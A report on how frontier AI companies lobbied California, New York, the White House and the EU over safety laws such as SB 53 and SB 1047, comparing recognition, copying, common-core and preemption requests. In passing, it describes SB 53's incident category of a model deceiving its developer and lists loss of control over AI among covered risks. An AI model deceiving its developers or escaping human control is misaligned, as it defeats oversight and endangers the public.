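# How Frontier AI Developers Lobbied for New Laws to Match Existing Safety Frameworks

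## Frontier AI safety laws and what it means to ask for alignment

Frontier AI safety laws require the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models to plan for catastrophic accidents and misuse, and to disclose what they are doing about them. California enacted the first such US law in September 2025, followed by New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act of 2024, while Congress has passed no equivalent. Since 2025 the companies and their trade associations have repeatedly asked lawmakers to make new laws match California's statute, a European code of practice, or the companies' own published policies. "Alignment" here means the fit between legal texts, not the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

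A company that sells one model in every state has an ordinary reason to want one set of rules, and a reason to want those rules to be the ones it already follows. Either motive leads it to ask legislators for "alignment", so the content of each request matters more than the word.

### Frontier developers, safety frameworks and SB 53

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. Most of the act's duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

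A safety framework is a document in which a frontier AI developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Typically, the developer names a dangerous capability in advance, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, then tests each new model for it and commits to particular safeguards if the model has it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. Several companies published such frameworks before any law required them.

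Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The law defines "catastrophic" risk narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be that a single incident of certain kinds would kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion.

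A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. Smaller frontier developers need to describe little more than the product and its intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical document companies already tend to publish with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains the same information.

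SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law also bars developers from retaliating against employees with safety responsibilities who report serious dangers or violations, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue the developer, seek an injunction, and recover attorney's fees if they win.

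Only the state attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause names only large developers. A company can be penalized for, among other things, breaking its own framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the bill's last committee hearing, notes that the bill does not prescribe particular standards for what companies disclose. So the company writes much of the rule that the state enforces, and a company with a vague framework has less to violate. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

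### The legal status of the EU Code of Practice

Discussions of "matching the EU" tend to blur two layers of the European arrangement, the AI Act and the EU Code of Practice. The Act is binding and requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties are broadly worded, and the Code, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, supplies the detail.

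The Code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta does not appear on the list. Signing simplifies a provider's dealings with the regulator, because the Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. A provider that does not sign must comply with the Act in some other way and show the Commission that its approach is adequate.

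Signing a code does not, however, settle whether a company complies with the Act. The Act's current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists. Complying with such a standard creates a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the regulator starts by assuming the company has met the duties the standard covers. Following a code creates no such presumption. EU lawmakers made this explicit in the amending regulation of July 2026 (Council of the European Union, 2026), which describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and removes the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the Union. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines.

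### Four forms of harmonization request

Suppose a senator in a state with no frontier AI law introduces a bill that would require large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours and undergo an independent audit every year, with penalties up to $10 million. Each of these provisions has appeared in a real bill. A company that wants the bill to "align" with existing rules could ask the senator, or Congress, for any of four things.

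The company might ask her to copy an existing text, and how strict that request is depends on which one. If she copies California's SB 53, the 72 hours become 15 days, the audit disappears and the maximum penalty falls to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 uses California's definitions but sets a 72-hour deadline and requires yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

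With recognition, by contrast, the senator keeps her text and adds a clause that counts a company as compliant if it follows some other regime. The audit requirement remains in the law but binds only companies that do not follow the other regime. SB 53 has a cautious recognition clause. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, but if it breaks that rule, it has violated California law. A clause saying that any signatory of the EU Code satisfies the senator's bill would be less cautious. It would contain no test of equivalence, and it would give a signature more legal weight in her state than the signature has in Europe.

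A company can also ask the senator to add nothing beyond the common core of existing laws, however she words it. Someone then has to decide what that core is. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frontier AI frameworks, including six state bills, the EU Code and a proposal by Anthropic. It finds four measures in all of them: having a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. The senator's audit is not among the four, so she would have to drop it. On a strict reading, she would also have to drop incident reporting, which appears in many of the frameworks but not all. The paper itself calls the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator" and questions whether they are enough.

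Finally, instead of lobbying the senator, the company could ask Congress to preempt state laws, meaning to displace them with a single federal one. Her bill could then pass unchanged and take effect, but later lose its force. The effect would depend on the federal text, which might set a minimum that states may exceed or bar them from legislating on the subject at all, and might be stricter or weaker than her bill. SB 53 already provides that it gives way where federal law preempts it, and it itself preempts local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted since the start of 2025. It is less clear whether anyone but Congress could displace the state laws. Crowell & Moring doubts that a reporting standard from the Federal Communications Commission would survive a legal challenge unless Congress had clearly delegated that power to it.

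### Three meanings of entrenchment

Critics say that requests like these entrench rules the companies already meet. Entrenching a rule means making it harder to replace or exceed, whether or not anyone intended that. The criticism combines three claims that need different evidence.

The mildest reading is that the new law writes current practice into statute. Testing this means comparing each legal duty with what the companies had published or done before the law existed. For SB 53, part of the answer is on record. California's legislators stated in the act that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough or consistently. Anthropic (2025), endorsing the bill, wrote that it would "formalize practices" that the company and many of its competitors already followed. These statements are good evidence of overlap on frameworks and system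 cards, but weaker evidence on incident reports to the state, which companies could not have filed before the state had a system to receive them.

Codifying existing practice is not obviously a fault, either. A company can abandon a voluntary policy when a competitor gets ahead, and Anthropic argued that, without a law, developers could face growing incentives to do so. In any case, "codifying existing practice" describes the EU Code less well. Analysts at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. If they are right, a company that asks a state to match the Code in full is asking for more than its industry was doing.

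A more serious claim is that a minimum has become a maximum. The best evidence for this is a stricter provision that disappears from a draft after a company objects by pointing to an existing law. A weaker final text alone proves little, since legislators drop provisions for many reasons. Preemption can also turn a minimum into a maximum directly, by forbidding states to go further. The ease of updating a law matters too. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to revise the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These recommendations take effect only if the Legislature acts on them, and the law requires no similar review of the duties it imposes. Illinois is evidence against the claim, because it went beyond California on audits with OpenAI's endorsement. That case shows that California's minimum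 did not become a maximum everywhere, but it doesn't rule out attempts to make it one.

The last claim, that the rules burden rivals, needs economic evidence, such as compliance costs by company, delayed releases, and firms that leave a market or never enter it. SB 53 exempts frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its requirements, so it is more likely to protect incumbents from a rich latecomer without a safety framework than from start-ups. Companies' requests to legislators are also evidence, but they need careful interpretation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded a complaint from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, that SB 53 focused on large developers and left out others with dangerous models. If the Legislature had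 accepted this argument, the law would have covered more small firms. But the complaint also has a safety rationale, and legislators acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks.

### What the public can see of the lobbying

Each of these tests depends on knowing who asked for what. Companies announce some of their positions in endorsements, such as Anthropic's, and testify at public hearings. They also send letters to legislative committees, whose staff may quote them at length. The committee analysis of SB 53 reproduces Anthropic's letter of support alongside the trade groups' objections. A letter can predate the latest version of a bill, however, and the committee staff warned that some organizations might not have had time to revise their positions after the previous week's amendments.

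Draft text is also public. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows seven rounds of amendment between February and September 2025, and anyone can compare the versions. For this bill, committee staff also listed the changes made "to address opposition concerns", including the removal of independent audits, but did not say which opponent had asked for which change.

Spending reports have the opposite weakness, since they identify the company but show little about what it asked for. San Francisco Public Press (2026), a nonprofit news organization that investigated the California and New York laws, found in state records that Anthropic had spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53. Anthropic could have spent that money pressing for a stronger bill, a weaker one, or some of each. Spending through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend without limit, is similarly hard to interpret, although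 their advertisements at least show which politicians and bills they oppose.

Records of the exchanges that could link an industry request to a change in a bill's text are mostly unavailable. California's Legislative Open Records Act exempts lawmakers' correspondence from disclosure. When the reporters asked for documents on industry contacts during the drafting of SB 53, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, did not respond, and legislative officials declined to release them. The investigation attributes the weakening of both laws to industry pressure. For California, the evidence is largely the timing and the companies' known objections, which make this plausible but don't establish who drafted what.

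In New York, the governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will soon pass a "chapter amendment", a follow-up bill that revises the new law. Nobody has to disclose the negotiations over the amendment's wording, so outsiders depend on what the participants choose to tell them. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's law, told San Francisco Public Press that Governor Kathy Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. Who had urged that approach on her office, and in what words, is not public.

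## Company safety policies as a model for law, 2023 to July 2025

Companies wrote safety frameworks shortly before legislators tried to require them. Anthropic released the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and it "soon set an industry standard", according to Last Week in AI Policy's *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (2025). That same month Scott Wiener, the California state senator who later wrote SB 53, proposed a similar requirement in SB 294. The bill would have required AI labs to "practice responsible scaling", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Frontier developers would have had to tell the state which risks they tested for, how they would respond to signs of danger, and when they would consider it unsafe to give a model unpredictable new abilities. A reviewing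 body would have assessed these plans and carried out audits where needed.

SB 294 was an "intent bill", a statement of aims that a legislator circulates for comment before drafting the full text. Wiener had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Its founder, Paul Christiano, argued that labs could avoid most of the risk if they had clear policies for spotting dangerous capabilities early, and that California could require such policies. Wiener had also consulted people in industry, so companies may have helped shape the idea. Still, a legislator made the proposal, nearly two years before Anthropic published its own model for a law.

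Other developers soon wrote frameworks too, including OpenAI (Preparedness Framework), Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework) and the smaller company Magic (AGI Readiness Policy). At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledging to publish similar documents. CSIS, which counts 20 signatories in all, thinks the wording was probably negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the summit. The pledge was voluntary, but legislators could now argue that a law would only hold companies to what they had already promised.

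### What SB 1047 required

Wiener made that argument for SB 1047, the full bill that followed. When the bill passed the Legislature in August 2024, his office said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that it "codifies commitments" the largest AI companies had already made voluntarily. This was true of the bill's core but much less so of its other provisions.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to write a "safety and security protocol" and follow it. The protocol had to include a way to test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer had to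 review the protocol every year and publish a redacted copy. These requirements resemble what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing.

But the developer also had to be able to promptly shut down every copy of the model it controlled. From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor each year. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Operators of large computing clusters had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. CSIS notes that the shutdown duty went well beyond anything negotiators had considered for the EU AI Act, and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes it.

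SB 1047 also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company policy might include the same rule, but the company would judge its own compliance, while under the bill a court could decide. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under the later SB 53.

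SB 1047 would have given company policies a legal role that SB 53 does not. In judging whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", a court could have considered whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparably powerful models. A company with a strong protocol could therefore have raised the standard for its competitors. If protocols were weak across the industry, the comparison could have helped developers defend themselves, although the bill made it relevant rather than conclusive.

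### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August 2024 and did not ask Wiener to amend it. The company argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models, because chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security and federal agencies have the expertise to handle them. States that competed for the same few specialists would, it said, spread that expertise more thinly. It also warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and that companies and engineers might leave California. OpenAI was content for states to legislate on other matters, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

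Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the threat of departures a "tired argument", since the bill would apply to any company offering services to Californians, wherever it was headquartered. The national security argument is harder to dismiss, but its weakness in 2024 was that California had no federal law to defer to. OpenAI pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, to voluntary commitments that it and other labs had made to the White House, and to three bills in Congress that it supported. According to OpenAI's letter, those bills would have backed the new US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research resources and trained workers. None of these measures would have imposed a safety duty on frontier developers. The governor was therefore choosing between SB 1047 and, for the time being, voluntary commitments.

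Anthropic addressed this point in its own letter to the governor the same day. It agreed that the federal government might in theory be best placed to deal with these risks, but feared that Congress would not act in time.

Other opponents had different reasons. In a letter to Newsom (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Meta, which lets outside developers download and build on its Llama models, worried about the effect on open-source work. Its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, said SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, supported the bill. In a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California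 Legislature* (2024), he said it was a "tough call" but thought California should probably pass the bill.

### Anthropic's amendments

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a seven-page "support if amended" letter with a detailed list of changes to the bill (Anthropic, 2024). The letter is one of the clearest early examples of a developer asking for a law modeled on company policy. Anthropic wrote that the bill's protocols were "broadly similar in spirit" to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and to its competitors' frameworks. It called these protocols the bill's "safety core" and proposed cutting most of the rest.

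Under Anthropic's version, a developer would have to write and publish a protocol, but the state would not decide what went into it. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if one was imminent or if a company had no protocol, did not implement the one it had, or misrepresented it. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its protocol fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the disaster, even if someone else had misused the model.

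The argument for this design was that nobody yet knew what worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's policy, and the first time they applied it to a product launch they found many ambiguities. The company warned that if the state set detailed rules too early, it might end up "locking the industry in" to poor practices. But a law that lets a company decide what its protocol contains is only as demanding as the company chooses to make it, at least until a disaster leads to litigation.

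In mid-August the committee passed an amended bill, and Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account. Nothing in the public record on SB 53 ties a company's requests to the bill's text as directly.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | No such division, but a new Board of Frontier Models, and power for the Government Operations Agency to regulate audits |
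| Sharply limit enforcement before any harm | Civil penalties on developers only after harm or under an imminent threat; court orders still available earlier |
| Leave the contents of the protocol to the company | A list of required contents, with the details left to the company |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Included, along with a comparison to other developers' protocols |
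| Remove references to perjury | No perjury penalty |
| Remove customer checks for cloud providers | Customer checks remain |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours |
| Exclude contractors from the whistleblower rules | Contractors still covered |

Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI saw the amendments as "more about optics than substance". He thought they would appease a couple of leading AI companies while doing little for universities and open-source developers. The table partly supports this view, since the changes follow a leading company's letter fairly closely and did not win over Meta or OpenAI. But narrowing penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger substantially changed the bill.

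On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and its own version. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this, and it did not endorse the bill. It still disliked the 72-hour deadline, the breadth of the whistleblower protections and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. It was also uneasy about the state's power to set binding requirements for auditors, but it listed outside audits in general among the ways to keep regulation adaptable.

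In this letter, Anthropic wrote that if a law required only transparency, companies could declare "very weak" safety practices and face only public disapproval, so the law also needed stronger incentives, such as liability. It also expected that more prescriptive rules could make sense once best practices had settled, perhaps in as little as two to three years, or between August 2026 and August 2027.

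### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but his reasons differed from OpenAI's. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, although smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Newsom also objected that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, even when no one was using the system in a high-risk setting.

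The veto gave the companies that wanted no state law the result they sought, but Newsom explicitly rejected their view that California should not legislate. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, as long as it rested on evidence. He had also objected to regulating by size, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test.

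Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI policy from a working group of experts to guide the next attempt at legislation. According to CSIS, the final version, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency and proposed evaluations by independent experts. Anthropic welcomed the group's focus on transparency and said that many of its recommendations already reflected "industry best practices which Anthropic adheres to". By then, the governor's experts and at least one large developer agreed that a law should be based on disclosure.

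Several of Anthropic's rejected requests also appear in SB 53, which sets a 15-day deadline for incident reports, puts no duties on cloud providers, and lets companies set their own standards. The resemblance does not prove that Anthropic's letter was the cause, since other opponents of SB 1047 also wanted a lighter bill and Wiener needed one that the governor would sign. It does show that the 15-day deadline began as a company's request rather than a neutral estimate of how long reporting takes.

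### OpenAI's offer to the White House

In early 2025 the White House asked for public comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and OpenAI submitted its proposals on 13 March (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI suggested that the federal government give AI companies, large and small, some relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to their models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* quotes OpenAI as calling this a "voluntary partnership" between the government and the private sector.

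The main reason OpenAI gave for asking the federal government to preempt state AI laws was the number of state bills. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) reported more than 781 and quoted the company's warning that state laws risked "bogging down innovation" and weakening American leadership in AI. That count is a poor measure of how many rules on catastrophic risk a frontier developer would face, because it covers AI bills of every kind, many of which would never pass. California's governor had just vetoed the state's only serious attempt at such rules.

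During the SB 1047 fight in August 2024, OpenAI had wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to regulate frontier models, and it cited Biden's executive order as evidence that this was under way. President Trump had since rescinded that order, and OpenAI's position had shifted. It now asked for protection from state law while offering only voluntary cooperation. Of the four kinds of harmonization request, this was preemption, with very little federal regulation to replace the state laws. A government that could examine models before release might well learn more from them than from a published framework, but under a voluntary arrangement the company could decide how much to show and could stop cooperating.

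### Anthropic's transparency proposal

That summer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress was considering and eventually dropped. He suggested that states could adopt narrow disclosure rules, which could give way once Congress enacted a national standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. OpenAI and Anthropic were both willing to see federal law eventually displace state law, but they differed over what should happen first. OpenAI wanted relief in return for voluntary access, while Amodei would let states regulate until Congress had a standard.

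On 7 July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency standard for large AI developers, meant for federal, state or international use. Each developer would have to publish a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces major risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025). It would also have to publish a system card summarizing its tests and protect employees who raised safety concerns, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

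In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic described the framework it wanted the law to require as "akin to" its own Responsible Scaling Policy and the policies of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It argued that a law would "standardize industry best practices without setting them in stone" and stop companies from withdrawing disclosures that were still voluntary. Anthropic opposed government-imposed technical standards because, it said, methods of testing models go out of date within months.

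Anthropic's 2025 proposal would entrench current practice in the mildest sense, by writing it into statute, and Anthropic presented that as its purpose. It did so again in December 2025, when it published its compliance framework for SB 53 and called for a federal law to enshrine practices that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow". Such a law does less good if a company can comply by publishing a weaker policy, as Anthropic had argued in August 2024 when it objected to transparency-only rules. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found the 2025 proposal and the Seoul commitments to be the lightest. It also found that Anthropic's proposal was the only one without security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, and called the omission surprising. Anthropic's July 2024 letter had described heightened security as part of what company frameworks do, so in this respect the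 proposed law was narrower than the practice it was meant to codify.

The proposal looks less self-serving in its choice of which companies to cover. Anthropic suggested covering developers with annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or with research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion. The revenue threshold is a fifth of SB 53's, so Anthropic's version would have covered smaller competitors. That fits the charge that incumbents want to burden rivals, but the spending test would also have covered a well-funded company that trains very capable models before it earns much revenue. Such a company can pose the same risks as an established one, and SB 53's revenue test would not cover it.

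### The EU Code and company frameworks

The final EU Code of Practice appeared in the same month as Anthropic's proposal, and its safety and security chapter has the same basis. The chapter includes the four measures that CSIS found in every framework it compared. It also protects whistleblowers, requires companies to secure their models, and sets deadlines for reporting incidents based on their severity.

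The American bills and the European regime differ mainly in the dangers that companies must consider. The American bills focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most add loss of control over AI. The European regime also covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, and it counts infrastructure disruption and environmental harm among the possible consequences. A developer that already had a framework for biological weapons and cyberattacks therefore had the right kind of document for Europe, but would have to extend it. EU regulators can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold.

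Companies also took part in the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers had closer access to the process than civil society organizations. Such access matters, but it is not enough to show which provisions a company changed. The final chapter still went further than the Seoul commitments.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the part of the Code closest to the companies' own safety policies. It objected that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were overreach. OpenAI signed the Code, and in August 2025 it asked California to treat that European commitment as enough.

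## OpenAI's August 2025 request that California accept the EU Code instead

OpenAI sent *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to Governor Newsom on 11 August 2025 and published it the next day. In it, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked the state to consider frontier developers compliant with its requirements when they "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" like the EU Code of Practice, or when they make a safety agreement with a federal agency. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI had already committed to working with CAISI and had announced that it would sign the Code, so it would have qualified under either condition.

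This was a very broad request for recognition. Either a signature or an agreement would be enough. Lehane did not propose checking whether the other regime matched California's or whether the developer was following it, and he did not limit the request to any particular duty.

He also never mentioned SB 53, although it was the obvious target. The Assembly had the 17 July version of the bill before it that day, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. That version still required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million, so OpenAI was trying to avoid a tougher bill than the one that eventually passed. GovTech describes the company as one of the bill's largest and most vocal opponents, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September list of registered positions doesn't include OpenAI on either side.

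In March 2025, OpenAI offered the White House voluntary access to its models in return for relief from state law. Its August letter offered California much the same exchange, with the EU Code as an alternative. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) describes the letter as a turnaround, because OpenAI had long wanted federal rules that would override state ones and turned to the states after the proposed moratorium failed in Congress. The change was smaller than that suggests, both because the two offers were so similar and because OpenAI's accompanying post (2025) put the federal agreement first and still called consistent federal guidelines the best approach.

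### What critics made of the letter

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote on X that the letter was "filled with misleading garbage about SB 53 and AI policy generally", according to *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a longer critique published on Substack soon after legislators narrowed the bill on 29 August, distinguishes harmonization from substitution. Harmonization aligns definitions and cuts duplicate paperwork, but the state can still enforce its own law. Substitution lets a company comply with one regime instead of the other, and the critique argues that OpenAI was asking for this.

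The distinction is useful, but several of the critique's quotations do not match the letter. One has OpenAI asking California to recognize "compliance" with other frameworks, whereas Lehane proposed requiring only a signature. Compliance would be a stricter condition, so the misquotation makes OpenAI's request look milder than it was.

### Testing OpenAI's reasons

Lehane mainly argued that California's rules would duplicate the Code, which he wrote "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". The requirements do overlap, but a developer could reuse much of what it had prepared for Europe, because SB 53 as enacted has each developer write its own framework and describe how it incorporates international standards. Lehane also warned of "inconsistencies" but gave no example of a duty in the Code that conflicts with one in California. Like OpenAI, Anthropic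 had signed the Code and preferred federal rules, but it endorsed SB 53 the following month.

The two regimes also differ in what they make public. The Code does call for publication, as CSIS found, but only where it is necessary for certain purposes. *The Safe Harbor Trap* goes a little too far when it argues that the Code mostly directs information to regulators and customers and treats public disclosure as optional. SB 53 requires every large developer to post its framework online, with limited redactions, so a company that relied on the Code alone could publish less.

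Lehane's argument about testing was stronger. He wrote that federal bodies can conduct reviews "that a state simply cannot do", because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. Even *The Safe Harbor Trap* concedes that California should not be testing models against classified biological threats. But SB 53 never gave the state that job. It requires companies to publish documents, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and third parties would have conducted the audits in the August version.

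A CAISI agreement covers much less than SB 53. OpenAI's commitment concerned evaluations of "national security-related capabilities", while the bill also covers issues such as a company's internal use of its models and retaliation against employees. CAISI's tests may involve classified information, and nobody has to publish the results. A secret test can still make a model safer if the developer acts on the results, but Californians can't tell from it whether the developer did.

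Lehane added that states "genuinely interested in safety" should give developers an incentive to work with such agencies. Recognition could have given that incentive to a company without an agreement, but OpenAI already had one, so it would have gained an exemption without promising anything new.

In the letter, Lehane argued that Chinese companies are unlikely to obey US state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry. The strength of this argument depends on how much the bill would slow developers down, which he did not estimate. SB 53 requires no license or waiting period, and a company can publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model. The law does not exempt foreign developers, though California might struggle to collect a penalty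 from a company in China. If extra rules help Chinese competitors, so should the EU Code, which OpenAI had volunteered to follow.

Finally, Lehane asked California to exempt small developers from rules that larger companies can better afford. He warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". According to OpenAI's post, that 1970 law made housing much harder to build because people had not understood its wider effects. The comparison is weak because, as *The Safe Harbor Trap* points out, CEQA involves long reviews of individual projects and many openings for lawsuits, and SB 53 has no such review process.

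The bill also already did most of what Lehane wanted for small firms. In August, its safety and transparency duties applied only to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names only xAI and OpenAI as companies known to have met both the revenue and computing thresholds. Legislators later raised the revenue threshold to $500 million but gave smaller frontier developers some lighter duties.

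Under Lehane's combined proposals, California's rules would have applied to almost no developers. Small developers would have been exempt, and large ones could have avoided the rules by signing the Code or making a federal agreement. Even Meta, which had refused to sign the Code, could have avoided them through an agreement with CAISI.

### Who could act on a broken promise

Suppose a developer signs the EU Code and promises in its published framework not to release a model with advanced hacking abilities until outside experts have tested the safeguards. A competitor then announces a similar model, and the developer releases its own without the tests. Nobody is hurt, so the developer has no critical safety incident to report.

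| Who might act | Under SB 53 as enacted | Under OpenAI's request as written |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Can sue for up to $1 million per violation, because the developer broke its own framework | Has no violation to allege, because the developer signed the Code |
| A safety employee who suffers retaliation for reporting the release | Can sue under SB 53's whistleblower rules | Read literally, has only California's general whistleblower law |
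| European Commission | Can act under the AI Act if the developer offers the model in the EU | The same |
| CAISI | Can test the model if the developer agrees, but cannot penalize it | The same |

If a developer broke its framework but announced that it had followed it, SB 53 would treat the false statement as a separate violation, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Under OpenAI's request, a developer that had signed the EU Code would be treated as complying with this rule too.

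The European Commission's powers only partly fill the gap. The Commission enforces EU law and has no duty to protect Californians from a model sold only in the United States. It also could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, so for the first seven months after SB 53 took effect, neither the attorney general nor the Commission could have fined the developer in this example. A developer that qualified through a CAISI agreement instead might not be subject to the Commission's enforcement at all.

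Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model the company was treating as a potential source of serious cyber harm. The attorney general can investigate such an allegation and sue if it holds up. If California had accepted OpenAI's August 2025 request, the company's signature on the EU Code would have been enough to answer the allegation.

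### How OpenAI could defend the request

OpenAI could reply that its critics read a sentence in a letter as if it were a statute. Lehane offered to discuss the proposal with Newsom's staff. He also wrote in the letter of "integrating the provisions" of the Code and of CAISI agreements into a "compliance pathway", which suggests that developers would have to follow those provisions, not just sign up to them. Legislators could have made that condition explicit and withdrawn recognition from any company that broke the Code.

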